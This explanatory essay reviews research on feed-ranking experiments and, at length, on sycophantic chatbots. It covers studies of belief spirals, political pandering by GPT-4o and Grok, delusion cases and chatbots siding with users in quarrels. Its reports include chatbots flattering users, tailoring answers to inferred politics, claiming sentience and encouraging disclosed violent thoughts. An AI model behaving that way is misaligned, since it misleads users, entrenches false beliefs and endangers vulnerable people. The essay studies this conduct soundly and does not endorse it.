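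The difference between switching on and switching off may well explain why Gauthier and colleagues found changes in opinions while the Meta experiments did not. It cannot explain the results for affective polarisation, which stayed the same in Gauthier and colleagues' study whichever way users switched. Piccardi and colleagues did shift people's warmth towards the other party, but with a much more targeted change than replacing one ordinary feed with another. Policy priorities and views on current events may also be easier to change than long-standing feelings about a party.

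Differences in the experiments' length do not explain the pattern well, since a week was enough to change feelings on X but three months was not enough on Facebook. Even six months is short compared with the years many people have spent on these platforms. An experiment with existing users cannot undo those years, so it would miss most of the effect if feeds polarise people mainly in their first few years of use.

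When effects are small, two studies can also seem to disagree because one reports a significant result and the other does not. Stray and colleagues found an effect on affective polarisation of 0.027 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues estimated that the smallest effect their sample could detect on the same outcome was 0.019. The two figures are close, and a gap that small is little evidence about whether feeds matter.

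### Effects on everyone at once

All these experiments changed the feeds of individuals and left the rest of society alone. They cannot detect effects that reach everyone, including the control group. A simple equation shows the problem:

change in a person's polarisation = a × (1 if their own feed changes, otherwise 0) + b × (share of other users whose feeds change)

Changing people's feeds can affect a person's polarisation directly, through their own feed (a), and indirectly, through other people whose feeds have changed (b). In an experiment with a few thousand people on a platform with millions of users, the share of other people whose feeds have changed is close to zero for both groups, so the difference between the groups is a. If the company changed the feed for everyone, the total effect would be a + b.

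Suppose a new ranking directly lowers the warmth gap by 1.5 degrees, as in Stray and colleagues' experiment, and let b be the further change in the gap from changing everyone else's feed. If b were −3, changing everyone's feed would lower the gap by 4.5 degrees. If b were +1.5, the gap would stay the same. An experiment on individuals would measure a 1.5-degree drop in both cases.

There are good reasons to think b is not zero. People who see fewer divisive posts may share fewer of them, which changes what their friends see. Politicians and journalists want to reach people, so they may also adapt as they learn which posts spread. If a feed rewards outrage, politicians may become angrier in speeches and on television too, which reach people who never use social media. Stray and colleagues expect such effects to add to the benefit of a better ranking. That seems likely, but they did not measure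 it, and some hostile posters might move to another platform.

The same limit applies to the null results. The Facebook experiments are strong evidence that reducing one person's like-minded content for three months does little to that person's attitudes, but we cannot learn from them what American politics would have been like if nobody's feed had favoured their own side for the previous ten years. Researchers could get closer to an answer by changing the feeds of whole towns, or of large groups of friends, and comparing them with others. But people in every town hear the same national politicians, so even then researchers would miss much of how politicians respond to the feeds.

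## Do agreeing chatbots make opinions more extreme?

If a chatbot agrees with people only because they have already told it their view, it is repeating their own opinion back to them. People who ask a chatbot what it thinks usually treat the answer as a second opinion, and those who don't notice the repetition will become surer than they should be, even if their reasoning is otherwise perfect.

### Counting agreement as evidence

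Suppose a user is 60% sure that a new tax will raise prices, and a chatbot agrees three times. The user thinks of the chatbot as an adviser that is right 80% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives the effect of each agreement:

new odds = old odds × P(chatbot agrees if the user is right) / P(chatbot agrees if the user is wrong)

Suppose a user is 60% confident in a belief, which means odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and treats a chatbot as an adviser that is right 80% of the time. Such an adviser agrees with a correct user 80% of the time and with a mistaken one 20% of the time, so each agreement multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or four. After three agreements, the user's confidence has risen to 86%, then 96%, then 99%. If the chatbot would have agreed whatever the truth was, each agreement should have multiplied the odds by one, leaving the user at 60%.

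Suppose a chatbot flatters half the time and answers honestly the other half. It agrees with a correct user 90% of the time and with a mistaken one 60% of the time, so each agreement multiplies the odds that the user is right by only 1.5. A user who knew this would become 69%, 77% and then 84% confident after three successive agreements. Disagreement would be as informative as it is from the honest adviser, because this chatbot disagrees only when it is answering honestly.

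The calculation treats the three answers as independent, but answers within one conversation rarely are. A chatbot builds on what it has already written, so even if it is honest, its second and third agreements should count as weaker evidence than its first.

### Does knowing about sycophancy protect the user?

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations between a chatbot and a user who is unsure which of two claims is true, for instance whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In each round, the user voices one of the claims, and is more likely to voice a claim the more they believe it. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports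 what the user has just said, true or not.

The user starts out 50% sure of the false claim and updates by Bayes' rule for 100 rounds, believing that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, ran 10,000 conversations at each level, and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the claim. Each misleading piece of evidence multiplies the odds of the claim by 1.5, so reaching 99% takes 12 more misleading pieces than accurate ones. This happened in half of the conversations with a chatbot that was always sycophantic, compared with fewer than 1%, by bad luck, when the chatbot was impartial. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one round out of ten raised the rate detectably.

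Restricting the chatbot to true facts helped but did not solve the problem. A randomly chosen piece of evidence points the wrong way 40% of the time, but the chance that at least one of two pieces does so is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. If a user voices the false claim, a chatbot that always picks the most agreeable fact will therefore give them misleading evidence in most rounds, even though every statement is true.

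Chandra and colleagues then told the user everything about the chatbot's strategy except how often it flattered, which the user had to work out from its replies. These users went wrong much less often. When the chatbot flattered in most rounds, they noticed and stopped trusting it. But when it flattered in 10% to 50% of rounds, they still went wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot. They also did worse with a chatbot that selected true facts than with one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to spot.

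In this model, then, knowing about sycophancy only partly protects the user. The simulated user has no friends, newspapers or doctor to consult, so a real person with other sources should be harder to mislead. Chandra and colleagues also cite an estimate that leading models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time, which is probably too high for this purpose. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, explains that the underlying study also counted cases where a chatbot gave up a wrong answer because the user rightly objected. Chatbots replaced a right answer with a wrong one in only about 15% of cases.

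### More confidence, no more knowledge

Agreement can also split a group who began with the same mild opinion. Suppose a hundred people all think claim A is 60% likely and claim B 40% likely. Sixty of them tell a chatbot they are leaning towards A, and forty say B. The chatbot gives each person examples that fit what they said, and they take these as new evidence. Eventually sixty people are certain of A and forty are certain of B. Average confidence in A is still 60%, so the group has learned nothing, but it now consists of two opposed camps.

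Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove the general result. If a chatbot draws its examples from the user's hypothesis h* instead of from the world, then averaging over users and examples gives

average of p(h | old evidence, chatbot's example) = p(h | old evidence)

for every hypothesis h. The average belief stays where it was, whatever the truth is, while each person's belief tends to concentrate on one hypothesis. If the examples came from the world, people's beliefs would move towards the truth.

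One experiment used a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all the numbers were even. GPT-5.1 then showed them further sequences, and they gave a guess and a confidence rating in each of three rounds. If someone guessed "increases by 2", a chatbot told to confirm guesses might show 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. A chatbot told to challenge guesses might show 2-8-14, which fits only the real rule.

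| Chatbot's sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People using the ordinary chatbot found the rule about as rarely as those using the one told to confirm their guesses. In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to praise people but not which numbers to show, and 11.8% found the rule. The choice of examples may therefore matter more than the praise, but each group had only about a hundred people, so the difference could be due to chance. The difference in discovery rates between the confirming and contradicting chatbots could also be due to chance. The effects on confidence are much clearer.

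Results from number puzzles may not apply to politics, because nobody in the game had held their view for years or had friends who shared it. Batista and Griffiths are unsure whether the effect would be weaker for political beliefs, because people hold them more firmly, or stronger, because developers train chatbots to avoid giving offence.

### Delusional spirals

In the most alarming cases, people came to believe extraordinary things during very long conversations with a chatbot. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who started using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he cut ties with his family. He came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him, but he continued to spiral into delusion. The Human Line Project, an organisation for people harmed in this way, has documented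 almost 300 cases.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat records of 19 such users. A Gemini model labelled the messages using 28 categories, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. Conversations tended to go on much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship.

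These figures don't measure how often chatbot users become delusional. Many of the 19 people came from a support group, others had already appeared in news stories, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Estimating a rate would require a random sample of users, most of whom would presumably not be delusional.

The study also had no comparison group. If chatbots flatter people nearly as often in ordinary long conversations, the 80% figure does little to explain why these 19 people became deluded. Some of them might have developed delusions anyway, and talked to the chatbot so much because they were already unwell. The logs are more useful for showing what happens during a spiral. For instance, Moore and colleagues found that when users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

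*Technological folie à deux* simulates how such a conversation might escalate. The simulated user begins by complaining that colleagues did not invite them to lunch, and wonders whether this was deliberate. The chatbot is sycophantic and the user is prone to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits existing beliefs, so each amplifies the other's suspicion. Chandra and colleagues' simulation did not require a biased user, which makes their result more surprising, but a biased user is probably more like the people in the logs.

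### Political opinions after a short chat

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how agreeing chatbots affect political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. The first, on gun control, used GPT-4o. One group's chatbot had no special instructions. According to PsyPost, a second group's chatbot affirmed their view, a third group's questioned it, and a control group talked about cats and dogs. Everyone rated their view on gun control, and how certain they were of it, before and after the conversation. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

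Iyer reports that the agreeing chatbot increased attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points compared with the control group, and certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeing chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points. These shifts are small, but they came from brief conversations on subjects where most people had probably already made up their minds.

GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to. Most people use chatbots without asking to be flattered, so this result may matter more for everyday use than the agreeing version's effect. In the number game, by contrast, an ordinary chatbot did raise confidence. The two experiments used different models and very different tasks, and a chatbot that picks examples for a puzzle may not be equally one-sided when discussing gun control.

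People enjoyed the agreeing chatbots more and preferred to use them. After talking to one, they rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. This makes the mistake in the tax example more likely, because people don't discount agreement they think is impartial.

The third experiment used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to test the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the person's view, while others only validated or disagreed with it. Among the chatbots that gave facts, the agreeing ones left people with more extreme views than the disagreeing ones did. There was no such difference among the chatbots that gave no facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the chat.

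*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar result. People used AI to look up ranked-choice voting, a less familiar subject, and received information for or against it in a neutral or flattering tone. The slant of the information strongly affected their attitudes, and flattery had a smaller effect. If a developer removed the flattery but left the selection of facts unchanged, most of the effect on opinions would therefore probably remain.

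### When the chatbot belongs to a party

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) measured both how extreme people's opinions were and another kind of polarisation, how they felt about the two parties. Each of 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans chose an issue and wrote down their position on it. They then discussed it with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that posed as a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers assigned the chatbot's party and its stance separately, which is hard to do with human partners because people from the other party usually disagree with the participant.

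The comparison group talked to an agreeing chatbot from their own party. Compared with them, people who talked to an agreeing chatbot from the other party had a 5.3-point smaller gap between their warmth towards their own party and their warmth towards the other, mostly because they felt warmer towards the other side. The gap was 3.1 points smaller for people who talked to a disagreeing chatbot from their own party, mostly because they felt cooler towards their own side. It was 3.0 points smaller for those who talked to a disagreeing chatbot from the other party, but that effect disappeared when the researchers counted only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance.

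Agreement can therefore make people less hostile if it seems to come from an opponent. However, everyone in the experiment had a political chat, so it cannot show whether the agreeing chatbot from a person's own party increased hostility or left it unchanged. Nearly all the effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed people again at least four weeks later.

People's own positions did not change detectably in any group, which seems to conflict with Rathje and colleagues' results. This may be partly because Kim and colleagues asked people how much they agreed with a summary of their own opinion, which they had been able to correct beforehand. Many probably agreed almost completely from the start, so they had little room to become more extreme.

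### How ChatGPT and Grok treat partisans

In most of these experiments, researchers told the chatbots whether to agree. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) examined how GPT-4o and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, respond to partisans without such instructions. They had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, play five kinds of American, from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment progressive. Each persona argued about immigration, elections and vaccines in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. The personas never stated their ideology, so the chatbots had to infer it from the arguments. The researchers ran each combination 100 times.

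The abstract of *AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved towards the persona's starting view in 60% to 90% of conversations. That range needs some caution because the model playing the persona, which had instructions to win the chatbot over, also judged whether it had succeeded. It ended the chat with one codeword for success and another if it gave up. Some of the views also deserved agreement, such as the mainstream liberal's belief that American elections are secure.

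The questions at the end of each session are better evidence, because the wording was identical for every persona. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave the most conservative persona a clear no in about 60% to 70% of cases, compared with over 85% for the centrist and liberal ones. The other answers typically acknowledged "concerns" before explaining that investigations had found no evidence. This hedging is much milder than telling conservatives that the claim was true. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said no almost every time, whatever the persona.

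The chatbots also tailored advice that had nothing to do with politics. ChatGPT gave 39% of its health-food restaurant recommendations to the most liberal of the five personas, and 66% of its recommendations of George Orwell's books to the most conservative. Each persona would have received 20% if ChatGPT had treated them alike.

The chatbot and the persona agreed slightly more closely in meaning on later topics in a session than on earlier ones. What a chatbot infers from an argument about vaccines may therefore affect how it discusses immigration. Memory that lasts between conversations could have the same effect over a longer period, but only if the model guesses the user's politics correctly, as Jain and colleagues found with real chat histories.

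Bisbee and colleagues checked whether this happens with real users by analysing 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. They scored wording from −1 for liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker", to 1 for conservative ones, such as "illegal immigrant". When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 points higher on average. The link was somewhat stronger when comparing different conversations by the same person, so the model seems to respond to the wording used in each conversation. However, repeating someone's terms can be ordinary politeness and does not prove that the model also adopts their opinion.

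Bisbee and colleagues regard their main estimates as an upper bound because the simulated partisans expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. The audit also had no human participants, so although it measured what chatbots offer to different people, it cannot show whether this would change anyone's opinion.

### Discounting a slanted adviser

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), models an AI that knows more than the user and whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels. In the model, the AI tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who underestimate this incentive mistake the tilt for information, so their political preferences distort their beliefs about facts. Users who understand the incentive correct for the predictable tilt, but they still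 learn less than they would from an impartial adviser.

Users can't always correct for an AI's bias by subtracting it. If an AI always overstates a policy's benefit by 10 points, a user who knows this can recover the true figure. But if it reports 20 both when the benefit is 5 and when it is 15, the user can't tell which is true, even if they understand why the AI exaggerates.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports signs of such discounting in an experiment with 1,510 Americans. Each participant faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger, and whether to support a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. They said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. One version of the chatbot resembled ordinary consumer chatbots, while the other had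 instructions to make people feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary version of the chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet it brought the opinions of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. The more flattering version brought people together less, but did not drive them apart compared with no chat.

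Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something useful from the chatbot and allowed for its usual slant. Several findings fit this explanation. Answers became more accurate on tasks with a correct solution, and people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than less frequent users did. Extra flattery, which people had no reason to expect, did have an effect. The explanation is still partly a guess, because the experiment did not directly measure how much people allowed for the slant.

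People also rarely argue about most of the tasks, so participants may have been more willing to change their minds than they would be about abortion. But this is the broadest of these experiments and includes a group that didn't chat with a bot, so it is good evidence that a chatbot can be measurably sycophantic without making people's decisions more extreme.

### Chatbots that moderate opinions

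John Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (*Financial Times*, March 2026) makes a similar case for politics. His analysis found that the main chatbots nudge people away from the most extreme positions and towards views closer to those of experts. Grok nudged people towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left. Even when the chatbots knew users' politics, they still nudged hardliners on both sides towards the middle.

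The data came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). The analysis therefore seems to compare chatbots' positions with existing survey answers. This can show which way chatbots push people's opinions, but not how far those opinions would move. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable".

Experiments that try to correct false beliefs do measure changes in people. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT, over three rounds, about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had first been told, in a short message, that it was biased against their side. A chatbot's ability to correct people therefore depends partly on whether they believe it is neutral. This is a problem because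 Rathje and colleagues' participants saw bias in the chatbots that challenged them.

### Moderating and accommodating at once

A chatbot can pull people towards the middle and still give each of them an answer that leans their way. Place opinions on a scale from 0 on the left to 100 on the right, and suppose the chatbot's own position is c. It adjusts its answer for each user:

chatbot's answer = c + a × (user's opinion − c)

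The parameter a measures how far the chatbot accommodates the user, from 0, where everyone gets the same answer, to 1, where the chatbot repeats the user's view. Suppose the user's view then moves a fifth of the way towards the answer.

With c at 50 and a at 0.5, a user at 90 gets an answer of 70 and moves to 86, while a user at 10 gets an answer of 30 and moves to 14. The two users receive very different answers, as Bisbee and colleagues' personas did, yet the gap between their opinions shrinks from 80 points to 72. Without accommodation it would have shrunk to 64, so accommodation halves the moderating effect.

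If c is 40, someone at 50 drifts slightly left while hardliners on both sides still move towards the centre, which is roughly the pattern Burn-Murdoch describes for GPT. If a is above 1, the chatbot goes further than the user and the gap grows. A chatbot told to validate someone and supply facts for their side may well do this. That would explain why the agreeing chatbot tested by Rathje and colleagues made views more extreme when the ordinary one did not.

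The calculation covers people's positions but not their confidence in them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who talked to the ordinary chatbot became more confident that they had made the right decision, even though their decisions moved closer to those of people who leaned the other way.

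## What happens to a quarrel when one side takes it to an agreeing chatbot?

A chatbot can draw on what many people have written about a political issue, but it usually has only the user's account of a private quarrel. The fullest study of conversations about such quarrels is the *Science* article by Cheng and colleagues. It reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total, including the one in which 800 people discussed a real conflict, and a count of how often chatbots take the user's side.

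### How often chatbots take the user's side

Between March and August 2025, Cheng and colleagues sent 11,587 messages to 11 models. Of these, 3,027 were open requests for advice, and 2,000 were posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the top comment had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The other 6,560 were statements about doing something potentially harmful, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

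On the Reddit posts, the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases on average when they could give only a verdict, and in 56% when they could answer freely. On the harmful statements, they endorsed the action 47% of the time, ranging from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek. The researchers did not collect human replies to these statements, so there is no human rate to compare with the 47%.

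The article's best-known finding is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This figure is a gap of 48 or 49 percentage points. People endorsed the user's action in 39% of their replies to the requests for advice, while a table in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint gives the models rates between 77% and 94%, with an average of 87%. The models therefore endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as people did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* presents the 49% as a relative increase, which would put the models at about 58%.

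These rates leave out most of the replies. Depending on the model, 57% to 86% of answers to the requests for advice neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected what the user had done. The same was true of 68% of people's answers. Cheng and colleagues excluded these replies because human checkers could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. If every reply counts, the models explicitly endorsed the user's action about 25% of the time and people 12%. The models still endorsed twice as often, but the gap is 13 points instead of 48. The models explicitly rejected the user's action about 3% of the time and people 19%, a larger gap of about 16 points.

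### The three experiments

In two of the experiments, each participant read one of four disputes adapted from Reddit and imagined being the narrator. In one, the narrator's wife is six weeks pregnant, and the narrator shares the news at a family Christmas three weeks after a sister-in-law's miscarriage. The sister-in-law finds out and cries for the rest of the day. Reddit users had judged all four narrators to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o's replies had cleared them. Participants read either GPT-4o's approving reply or a version that gave the Reddit users' verdict instead.

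In the third experiment, people talked to a version of GPT-4o about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had told the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. They accepted only people who had experienced something very similar to one of four fairly mild examples, such as not inviting a sibling to a small party.

Afterwards, everyone rated how far they were in the right on a scale from one to seven. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves, which together measured their willingness to repair the relationship. The table shows how the group that got the agreeing reply or chatbot differed from the group that got the disapproving one.

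| Experiment | People | Sense of being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story, with a friendly or impersonal reply | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Story, with a reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, eight-turn chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The percentages are relative to the disapproving group's average, so they depend on the scale starting at one rather than zero. On a scale from zero to six, the same one-point difference in the live chat would be 33% instead of 25%. The differences in points are therefore a better guide. Judging by the confidence intervals, the live-chat differences are about 0.6 standard deviations for rightness and 0.3 for repair.

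The effects were probably smaller in the live chat because people knew far more about their own conflict than the chatbot did, and had presumably already formed an opinion. Someone reading a story had only a few paragraphs and one verdict on which to base a judgment.

Participants in the story experiments also wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute. In the disapproving group, 75% of the letters included an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% in the agreeing group. However, the instructions asked participants to explain "why you are in the right or in the wrong", so some may have repeated the verdict they had just read.

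### Why agreement might have this effect

Cheng and colleagues suggest that an agreeing chatbot keeps people's attention on themselves. In the live chats, it mentioned the other person less often than the disapproving chatbot did, and fewer than one in ten of its replies addressed that person's point of view. Someone who isn't thinking about their sister's disappointment has less reason to apologise for leaving her out.

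This analysis was exploratory, and a chatbot that has to argue that the user behaved badly will naturally talk about the person they hurt. The disapproval, rather than the other person's perspective, could be changing people's minds. Testing a chatbot that took the user's side but also described the other person's view would help to separate the two explanations.

A friendly tone made no detectable difference to people's judgments. In the first story experiment, some replies began with "Hey there" and sounded like a close friend, while others made the same points impersonally. People may respond mainly to the verdict, since "you're not in the wrong" clears them whatever the tone. Training a model to be warm has been found to make it agree more, but the two findings are compatible because this experiment changed the tone and kept the verdict fixed.

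Tone seemed to affect how much trust the chatbot gained by agreeing. When its style was impersonal, agreement raised trust in its morals by 0.61 points on a scale from zero to seven, but when its style was friendly, agreement made almost no difference. A chatbot that disagrees kindly may therefore lose little trust, although the result was only just statistically significant.

In the second story experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the adviser more when told it was human, but this did not detectably change how much the verdict swayed them. People who see the AI label have a reason to doubt the adviser's competence, but they don't learn from it that the adviser would have agreed with almost anyone.

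In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the agreeing chatbot and varied a banner above the chat. A banner identifying the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. A warning that it might agree "even when you are wrong" reduced people's trust in it and how objective they thought it was by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Their sense of being in the right fell by only 0.08, which was not statistically significant. The true reduction could be as large as 0.19, so a small benefit is still possible. Everyone in this study used the agreeing chatbot, so it does not replicate the original comparison.

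### Why people trusted the agreeing chatbot more

After the live chat, people who had used the agreeing chatbot rated its competence 8% higher and its morals 9% higher than the other group rated theirs. They were also 13% more willing to use it again. People enjoy approval, and someone who already thinks they behaved reasonably will tend to see an approving reply as accurate.

Few people seem to have noticed the slant. In their written comments, 7% of those with the agreeing chatbot described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those with the disapproving one. In the second story experiment, agreement had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. The researchers did not assign those perceptions at random, so something else may have caused the difference.

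People like agreement only up to a point. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found an extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' result, because even the ordinary version tended to take people's side, unlike the disapproving chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' study.

### What a neutral chatbot would add

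The live chat had no neutral version, so nobody knows whether people left to themselves would have been closer to the agreeing group's average rating of about 5.2 or the disapproving group's 4.2. Conlon and Schwardmann also criticise the lack of a group that used no AI. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing neutral version and add that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval.

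A later preregistered study by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 people, compared an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one. It was part of the project that also followed people through three weeks of chatbot use. After one conversation, people who had used the agreeing chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had used the neutral one.

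This null result counts against the proposed mechanism, that an agreeing chatbot makes people think less about the other side. It does not directly contradict the main findings, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right or being willing to apologise. A person can decide that neither they nor their sister did anything wrong. Participants may also have taken the neutral replies as approval, even though the researchers used a second model call to remove validating language. Still, the result makes it more likely that much of the original gap came from the disapproving chatbot.

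It is also unclear which group in the live chat ended up with the better judgment. The researchers deliberately chose conflicts in which either side might have a case. Some people with the agreeing chatbot may have been right to feel they had done nothing wrong, and some with the disapproving one may have felt guilty for no good reason. The disapproving chatbot was not a sensible adviser either, since it called keeping a party small "morally unacceptable". The experiment shows that people's judgments follow the chatbot's, which is worrying if chatbots agree with nearly everyone, but it doesn't show that people should have apologised more.

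### Are strangers on Reddit the right comparison?

The stories and much of the audit rely on verdicts from Reddit. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned this in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a July 2026 letter in *Science*. According to *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng argued that popular online comments and expert replies may not reflect how people respond to each other in real life, where they are likely to flatter each other too.

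In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human comparison is perfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors, assistants and neutral outsiders, often all at once. They chose judges with no stake in the dispute because users often see AI as neutral and objective. They had also checked their results against the judgments of paid online workers, and the conclusion held. It is still unclear whether a user's friends would differ from chatbots more or less than these judges did. Friends may take each other's side more readily than strangers do, but they may also know the other person in the quarrel.

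Meng's objection weakens the estimated gap between chatbots and people more than it weakens the claim that chatbots lean towards the user. Reddit's commenters read the same one-sided posts as the models, so hearing only one side cannot explain why the models were more lenient. Other tests show the lean without using human verdicts as the standard. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent judgments of disputes with those they gave when replying to the writer. All seven, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, switched from "in the wrong" to "not in the wrong" significantly more often than the reverse. When the posts expressed unpopular opinions, models that had disagreed tended to shift to partial agreement, and rarely or never to full agreement.

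According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), the clearest sign of excessive sycophancy is siding with both parties to the same conflict, which ELEPHANT also tests for. As the paper's title indicates, sycophancy also varies with how people access a model. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o through the interface that programmers use, so the rates in the ChatGPT app may have been higher or lower.

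### From intentions to real quarrels

None of the experiments followed a quarrel to its end. Minutes after the chat, participants rated their intentions about a past conflict, but people often mean to apologise and then don't. *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, states in its one-line abstract that sycophantic AI "distorts social judgments and behaviors". The experiments support the claim about judgments better than the claim about behaviour. Myra Cheng also expressed a worry to Stanford University (2026) that people will "lose the skills" to handle difficult social situations, which a single conversation cannot test.

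People in real quarrels often consult others besides the chatbot. Anthropic found that 22% of people who asked Claude for personal guidance mentioned having sought support elsewhere, such as from family, friends or professionals. A second opinion might undo some of the chatbot's influence, or strengthen it if the other adviser also agrees with the user. The other person in the quarrel may also give an account of events that the chatbot never had.

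All the participants lived in the United States and spoke fluent English. People elsewhere may have different ideas about when someone owes an apology and whether an adviser should take sides, so the effects could be larger or smaller there.

Newer models have also replaced the ones in the audit. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their own decision tasks to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time. Claude has become less sycophantic about relationships, according to Anthropic's tests. The audit's percentages therefore describe chatbots in mid-2025. The experiments with people should go out of date more slowly, because the researchers fixed in advance whether each reply or chatbot would agree, so the results do not depend on how often newer models take the user's side.

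## Does long use of an affirming chatbot change people's other relationships?

The quarrel experiments each tested a single reply or conversation, but many people talk to a chatbot about their lives week after week, and repeated affirmation could have wider effects. People who get used to a chatbot that always takes their side may start to find friends and relatives, who are sometimes tired or blunt, less satisfying.

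### How many people confide in chatbots

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for support or companionship vary a lot with the wording of the question. In surveys that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, 12% of American teenagers and over 20% of young adults turned to chatbots for personal support. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, sampled to match the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The paper also mentions reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers use AI companions. That figure may include many who tried a companion app once or twice, which would explain why it is so much higher than the 12%.

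Among the British adults who had turned to AI in this way, 68% had used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used one designed for companionship.

A small group accounts for much of the emotional use. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search more than three million conversations for signs such as affection or dependence. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most people rarely or never showed most of these signs. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An experiment on ordinary users could therefore find a small average effect and miss a large one in this group.

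### The support people want from friends

Ibrahim and colleagues ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 Americans. In the first, 228 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on, then rated how important several kinds of support would be from someone close to them or from an AI system. People wanted much more emotional support, meaning understanding and care, from a person than from AI (d = 0.77). They also wanted much more esteem support, such as validation and recognition of their strengths, from a person (d = 0.64). Ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not detectably differ.

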